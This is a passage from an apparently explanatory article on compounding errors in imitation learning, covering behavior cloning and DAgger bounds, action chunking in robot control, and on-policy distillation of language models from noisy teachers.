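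Judah, Fern and colleagues (2014) point out in *Active Imitation Learning* that recorded demonstrations also take work, since the expert has to perform the task from beginning to end. They instead have the learner select individual states for the expert to label. Attia and Dayan describe one such algorithm, RAIL, which keeps forward training's sequence of T rounds but trains a policy for all time steps in each round, so a usable policy is likely to appear well before the last one.

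DAgger needed no more labels than behavior cloning in the racing game, so the practical objection is mainly that it requires access to the expert. This objection is decisive when only old recordings are available.

### A low error rate may be out of reach

In the bound T²ε, ε is the error rate on the expert's states, while in uTε it is the error rate on the learner's own states, which may be more varied and harder to handle. Suppose T = 100 and u = 5. A clone with an error rate of 0.001 on the expert's states has a bound of 100² × 0.001 = 10 on its extra cost. If forward training can only reach an error rate of 0.02 on the learner's own states, its bound is also 5 × 100 × 0.02 = 10. Forward training has the better bound only if its error rate is less than T/u times the clone's, which is 20 times in this example.

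Under DAgger's guarantee, as Bagnell describes it, either training finds a policy that makes about Tε mistakes, or the supervised problem becomes too hard for any available policy to keep its error down to ε. The second outcome could occur in the Mario game, where the planner has access to the game's full internal state and the learner gets only features of the screen. If two situations have the same features but require different buttons, no amount of labeling will let the learner match the planner in both.

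Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, describe a more serious case, in which an expert takes a short road with a cliff on each side. No policy available to the learner can stay on that road, although one could drive a longer, safer route. A learner that imitates the expert heads for the narrow road instead of the safer one. Its error rate there is bound to be high, and it eventually falls off.

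A low error rate can also be misleading. Ross and Bagnell imagine a learner that drives straight off a cliff. After that, the expert's only advice is to keep going straight, and the learner agrees. If it goes over at the first of 100 steps, its error rate on its own states is 0.01, although the whole run is a disaster. The bound accounts for this because even the expert cannot recover from the fall, so u is 100 and uTε is also 100.

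Their method, AggreVaTe, trains the learner on the future cost of each action if the expert took over afterwards, so driving off the cliff counts as a far worse mistake than drifting toward the verge. It still fails on the narrow road, because the expert's future cost there is low even though the learner's would be high. It also needs much more data than DAgger, because estimating the cost of one action may take an entire run, while DAgger can collect a label at every step.

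## How the assumptions have fared

The 2010 theorem takes the learner's error rate on the expert's states, ε, as given. An engineer usually starts with a fixed number of demonstrations and wants to know how good a policy those demonstrations can produce.

### From error rates to demonstrations

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, analyzed tasks with a finite list of S states, where knowing the expert's action in one state doesn't help predict its action in another. After n demonstrations of T steps each by a deterministic expert, behavior cloning falls short of the expert by at most order ST²/n. The learner copies the expert in every state the demonstrations cover, so it errs only in states they missed. The expert enters such a state with probability of order S/n per step, and substituting S/n for ε in Ross and Bagnell's T²ε bound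 gives ST²/n.

They also proved that no method can improve on this in the worst case, even one that runs the task n times itself and queries the expert in every state it reaches. Ross and Bagnell's tight example cannot be used to prove this, since one demonstration is enough to solve it. In the hard tasks of the 2020 paper, the learner reaches states that never came up in training. It has no data on the expert's action there or on where any action would lead, so it has to guess, and after a wrong guess it fails for the rest of the run. The recoverability constant u is then close to T, which makes DAgger's guarantee quadratic as well. When mistakes are easy to repair, querying the expert helps in tasks of this kind. Foster and colleagues describe the gap as between uT and T².

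A learner that knows exactly how actions change the state can do better without further help from the expert. The MIMIC-MD algorithm copies the expert in the states it has seen, and elsewhere picks actions that bring its state distribution close to the demonstrated one. Rajaraman and colleagues showed that its shortfall is at most of order ST^(3/2)/n. In a 2021 follow-up, they proved that no algorithm can reduce the power of T below 3/2 when the task has three or more states and the expert can be of any quality.

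### Counting faulty runs instead of faulty decisions

In 2024, Foster and colleagues obtained a much more favorable result for learners that generalize between states. Let ρ be the probability that the learner disagrees with a deterministic expert at least once in a run. As in the proof of the T²ε bound, the two follow the same path until they first disagree, so ρ is the same whichever of them is in control, and the calculation does not need to account for distribution shift. If R is the largest total reward a run can earn, the learner can lose at most R in a run with a disagreement, so its expected shortfall is at most Rρ.

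Behavior cloning can reduce ρ by training with the *log loss*. The penalty for each recorded decision is log(1/p), where p is the probability that the learner gave to the expert's action. Adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities, so the lowest total penalty goes to the policy most likely to reproduce the recorded runs from beginning to end. Suppose the learner chooses among M candidate policies and one of them is the expert's. With probability at least 1 − δ, its shortfall after n demonstrations is at most

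8R × ln(2M/δ) / n.

The horizon does not appear in the bound. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, it is 14 percent of R for runs of any length.

This is consistent with the T²ε bound. A faulty run contains between 1 and T disagreements, so the error rate ε on the expert's states lies between ρ/T and ρ. If each faulty run has one disagreement, ε is ρ/T and T²ε equals Tρ, which is the new bound when R = T. If the learner disagrees at every step of its faulty runs, ε is ρ and T²ε is T times that bound. Earlier analyses combined the highest ε that n demonstrations allow with the greatest harm per error. The two cannot occur together, because a learner whose errors all fall in the same few runs can do harm only in those runs.

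The effect of task length T on the result depends partly on how the task is rewarded. If a run gets a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the maximum total reward R is 1 and longer tasks need no more demonstrations. If every step can get a reward of 1, R is T and the number of demonstrations needed grows linearly with T. In this second setting, an expert who randomizes can push that number back up to order T².

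The number of candidate policies must not grow with T either. A single policy shared by all time steps meets this condition, but forward training learns a separate policy for each step. With m candidates for each step, ln M is T × ln m, so the bound for R = T is quadratic in T again. Interaction helps here because a log-loss version of DAgger replaces R with u in the bound, apart from logarithmic factors. For shared policies, Foster and colleagues constructed a two-state task with u = 1 in which every method, interactive or not, can lose on the order of T/n.

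The choice of loss matters less than it may seem. The 0-1 loss gives the same kind of bound as log loss if the learner fits every demonstration exactly. When training is imperfect, Foster and colleagues find that the 0-1 bound regains a factor of T and the log-loss bound does not, but they measure error per decision for the 0-1 loss and per run for log loss. If the learner has a fixed error at every decision, as in the 2010 theorem, the factor of T returns under either loss.

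Foster and colleagues also tested tasks whose length, T, they could vary, rescaling the rewards so that the expert's average total stayed the same. In Walker2d, a simulated walking figure, and the Atari game Beamrider, the learner's shortfall relative to the expert did not grow as T rose from 50 to 500. It did grow when a small language model had to close a string of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the more complex policy that longer strings require. The size of the expert network's weights also rose with T, which supports their explanation.

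### Learners that cannot copy the expert

In those experiments the learner had the same network architecture as the expert, so it could in principle copy the expert exactly. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, including Bagnell, had called this the easy regime in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021). With enough data, the learner's error on the states the expert visits falls to zero, so there is no error to compound.

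In the "hard" regime, no available policy matches the expert, and the learner can reach states that the expert never visits. Some error remains no matter how many demonstrations the engineer collects, and no demonstration shows how to recover from those states. The engineer can rule out a cost of order T²ε only with repeated access to the expert.

A "Goldilocks" regime lies between these, where the learner still cannot match the expert, but the expert occasionally visits every state the learner reaches. If C is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the learner visits a state to how often the expert does, the extra cost of behavior cloning is at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε, with ε measured on the expert's states. For T = 100, u = 5, ε = 0.001 and C = 10, this limit is 5 instead of the 10 given by T²ε, but at C = 20 both expressions equal 10.

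For this middle regime, Spencer and colleagues proposed a family of methods called ALICE, which need a simulator but no new labels. One version runs the learner in the simulator to see which states it reaches, then gives more weight to demonstrations from those states. With exact weights, the bound is uTε, where ε is effectively the error rate on the learner's states. Estimating the weights adds further error.

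Standard benchmarks left Spencer and colleagues no room to show an improvement, because plain behavior cloning already came close to the expert. With 25 demonstrations, it scored 5,349 on Walker2d, against the expert's 5,496, and 4,605 on HalfCheetah, a running task, against 4,487. It lagged more clearly on Ant, a four-legged walker, with 3,353 against 4,186, though scores there varied widely. Spencer and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks belong to the easy regime and cannot reveal the compounding that engineers see in practice. Walker2d is also one of Foster and colleagues' main tests, so the flat curve they found there is weak evidence about robots that cannot match their demonstrators.

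Robots often cannot do everything the expert does. A human driver may understand a hand gesture at an intersection that a car's software cannot read, and a humanoid robot does not move like the person it copies. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study such learners when they can practice in the environment but cannot query the expert. These learners must make some mistakes, so they need practice to find out which ones are serious. The method infers possible rewards from the demonstrations and trains the learner on them, starting practice runs from demonstrated states. It can avoid quadratic compounding if, in those states, the learner's policies come close enough to the best possible improvement under any reward considered. This condition may fail for a robot that can finish a backflip from halfway but can never get halfway, so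 the researchers also start practice from states visited by policies the robot can carry out.

### Continuous actions

The 0-1 loss suits discrete actions, such as button presses, but robot arm commands are continuous numbers, which a learner almost never reproduces exactly. Its 0-1 error rate ε is therefore close to 1, and the T²ε bound guarantees nothing. For continuous actions, the analysis has to measure error by the distance between the learner's action and the expert's.

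Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) show in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that small distances can grow exponentially. In their worst case, a robot that is a distance d from where the expert would be takes an action that is also off by d. The two gaps add up in the next state, so the distance doubles at every step. Over T steps, a learner whose actions are within ε of the expert's on average, on the expert's states, can lose an amount of order 2^T × ε. This is an existence result for smooth, deterministic dynamics, and the maximum reward still caps the loss. For an arm that moves to each commanded position, the gap grows by about ε per step instead of doubling, and the total loss is again of order T²ε.

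Most recent robot policies use *action chunking*. They predict several actions from one observation and carry out some or all of them before using a new observation. Within a chunk of k actions, the learner keeps responding to the gap d at its start, so the gap grows to (k + 1)d instead of 2^k × d. Over a run of T steps, the loss is at most of order (k + 1)^(T/k) × ε, if the policy can predict the expert's actions that far ahead to within ε. For T = 20 and k = 10, the factor multiplying ε falls from about a million to 121.

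In Lazzati and colleagues' model, chunking protects against compounding errors by relying on older observations, in which less error has built up. They tested the common explanation, that chunking leaves fewer decisions in which to go wrong, with *delayed* policies. These choose a fresh action at every step but base it on an observation from k steps earlier. They make as many decisions as an ordinary policy, yet they have the same bound as chunking.

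They compared the policies on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and on Robomimic, which includes a difficult task called Tool Hang.

| Policy | Success on Libero-90 | Success on Tool Hang |
|---|---|---|
| One action from the current observation | 68.9% | 28.0% |
| Action chunks | 89.2% | 75.2% |
| Fixed delay | 94.0% | 51.6% |
| Random delay at each step | 93.6% | 71.8% |

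On Libero-90, the fixed delay did better than chunking, which counts against both the fewer-decisions explanation and the idea that robots must commit to a smooth sequence of movements. The demonstrators' habits account for part of the benefit. When opening a drawer, they paused at the handle before pulling, and a policy given only the current observation has no information about how long it has waited. On average, the demonstrators' actions were easiest to predict from an observation ten steps old. But chunking also helped considerably on several tasks where old observations predicted no better than current ones, so pauses are not the whole explanation. Training on chunks improved policies that executed one action at a time, but it gave no meaningful advantage over training a delayed policy directly.

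On Tool Hang, the fixed delay recovered only half of chunking's gain, while random delays recovered most of it. Lazzati and colleagues infer that a chunked policy works partly as an ensemble, a group of predictors more reliable than any one member. Random delays also matched or exceeded chunking in three tasks on a real robot arm, with 50 trials each. The robots in these experiments received 15 to 20 commands a second. At 50 to 60 a second, delayed policies could not match chunking, so committing to short sequences of actions seems to matter at these higher rates.

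In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, from the same month, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of compounding errors with that of experts who rely on memory. In their main test, a simulated robot screwed a leg into a tabletop. The policies saw the two latest camera frames and executed between 1 and 15 actions before using new frames. Policies trained on human demonstrations did best with a medium number of actions. Policies trained on a scripted expert that used only the current and previous states did best when they executed one action at a time. When hidden pauses and repeated alignment movements were added to the script, executing more actions at a time worked better again.

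If executing long stretches of actions helped mainly by limiting compounding errors, other remedies for those errors should have made short stretches more attractive, but the effect was small. Executing four actions at a time was best with only 100 demonstrations of the simple script, and the best length hardly changed between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations. Three rounds of HG-DAgger, in which a person decides when the expert should take over, shifted the best length slightly for the simple script and not noticeably for the script with hidden pauses. These tests covered one simulated task, and the expert's corrections contained the same hidden pauses as its demonstrations, so the corrections could not resolve the ambiguity those pauses caused.

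The 2010 analysis assumes that the expert always acts the same way in a given state. When an expert relies on things the learner cannot see, the learner makes errors even in the states the expert visits, before any distribution shift. More memory helps. When trained on 1,000 demonstrations from the script with hidden pauses, policies given 12 to 20 frames and executing fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2 percent success, compared with 90.6 percent for the best two-frame policy.

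### Imperfect teachers and language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. In imitation learning terms, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and T is the length of the answer. Training a student model on answers recorded from a teacher model is behavior cloning. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores each token. The student therefore trains on states that its own tokens led to, with the teacher as the expert, as in DAgger. Because the teacher is a program, it can score far more states than a person could label.

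The success of this method is puzzling given Foster and colleagues' result. If the student can represent the teacher, recorded answers should work about as well as this method in the worst case. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, suggest that the reason is noise in the teacher. In their model, the teacher follows a good policy with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise picks a token from a noise distribution. The student's goal is to match only the good policy.

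With recorded answers alone, the data needed can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − η)^T. For η = 0.1 and T = 100, only about one answer in 38,000 is sure to be free of noise, so the records contain almost no examples of what the good policy does late in a clean answer. A student that writes its own answers can reach those late states once it has learned the earlier steps, and the teacher's advice there is still right at least nine times in ten. If the student knows the noise distribution, the number of rounds it needs grows no faster than T². If the noise is unknown, Sriraman and colleagues assume that the good policy is deterministic and that its token remains the teacher's most likely choice, and the number of rounds then does not depend on T.

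Their experiments support learning on the student's own states, but not every current form of on-policy distillation. In one task, a small model had to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the steps. A noisy teacher corrupted each token with probability 0.2 and wrote only random tokens after its first error. With this teacher, behavior cloning and two standard forms of on-policy distillation learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions. Two variants based on the theory, in which the student always writes its most probable token instead of sampling, reached perfect accuracy. With a noise-free teacher, behavior cloning learned fastest.

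The other task was GSM-8K, a set of math word problems, with a student about a quarter of the teacher's size. When the teacher answered normally, with about 60 percent accuracy, all the on-policy methods did much better than behavior cloning. Noise may not be the only reason, since a student that small may be unable to represent its teacher. When Sriraman and colleagues then made the teacher's token choices so random that it solved no problems, only one of their two variants still learned anything from it.
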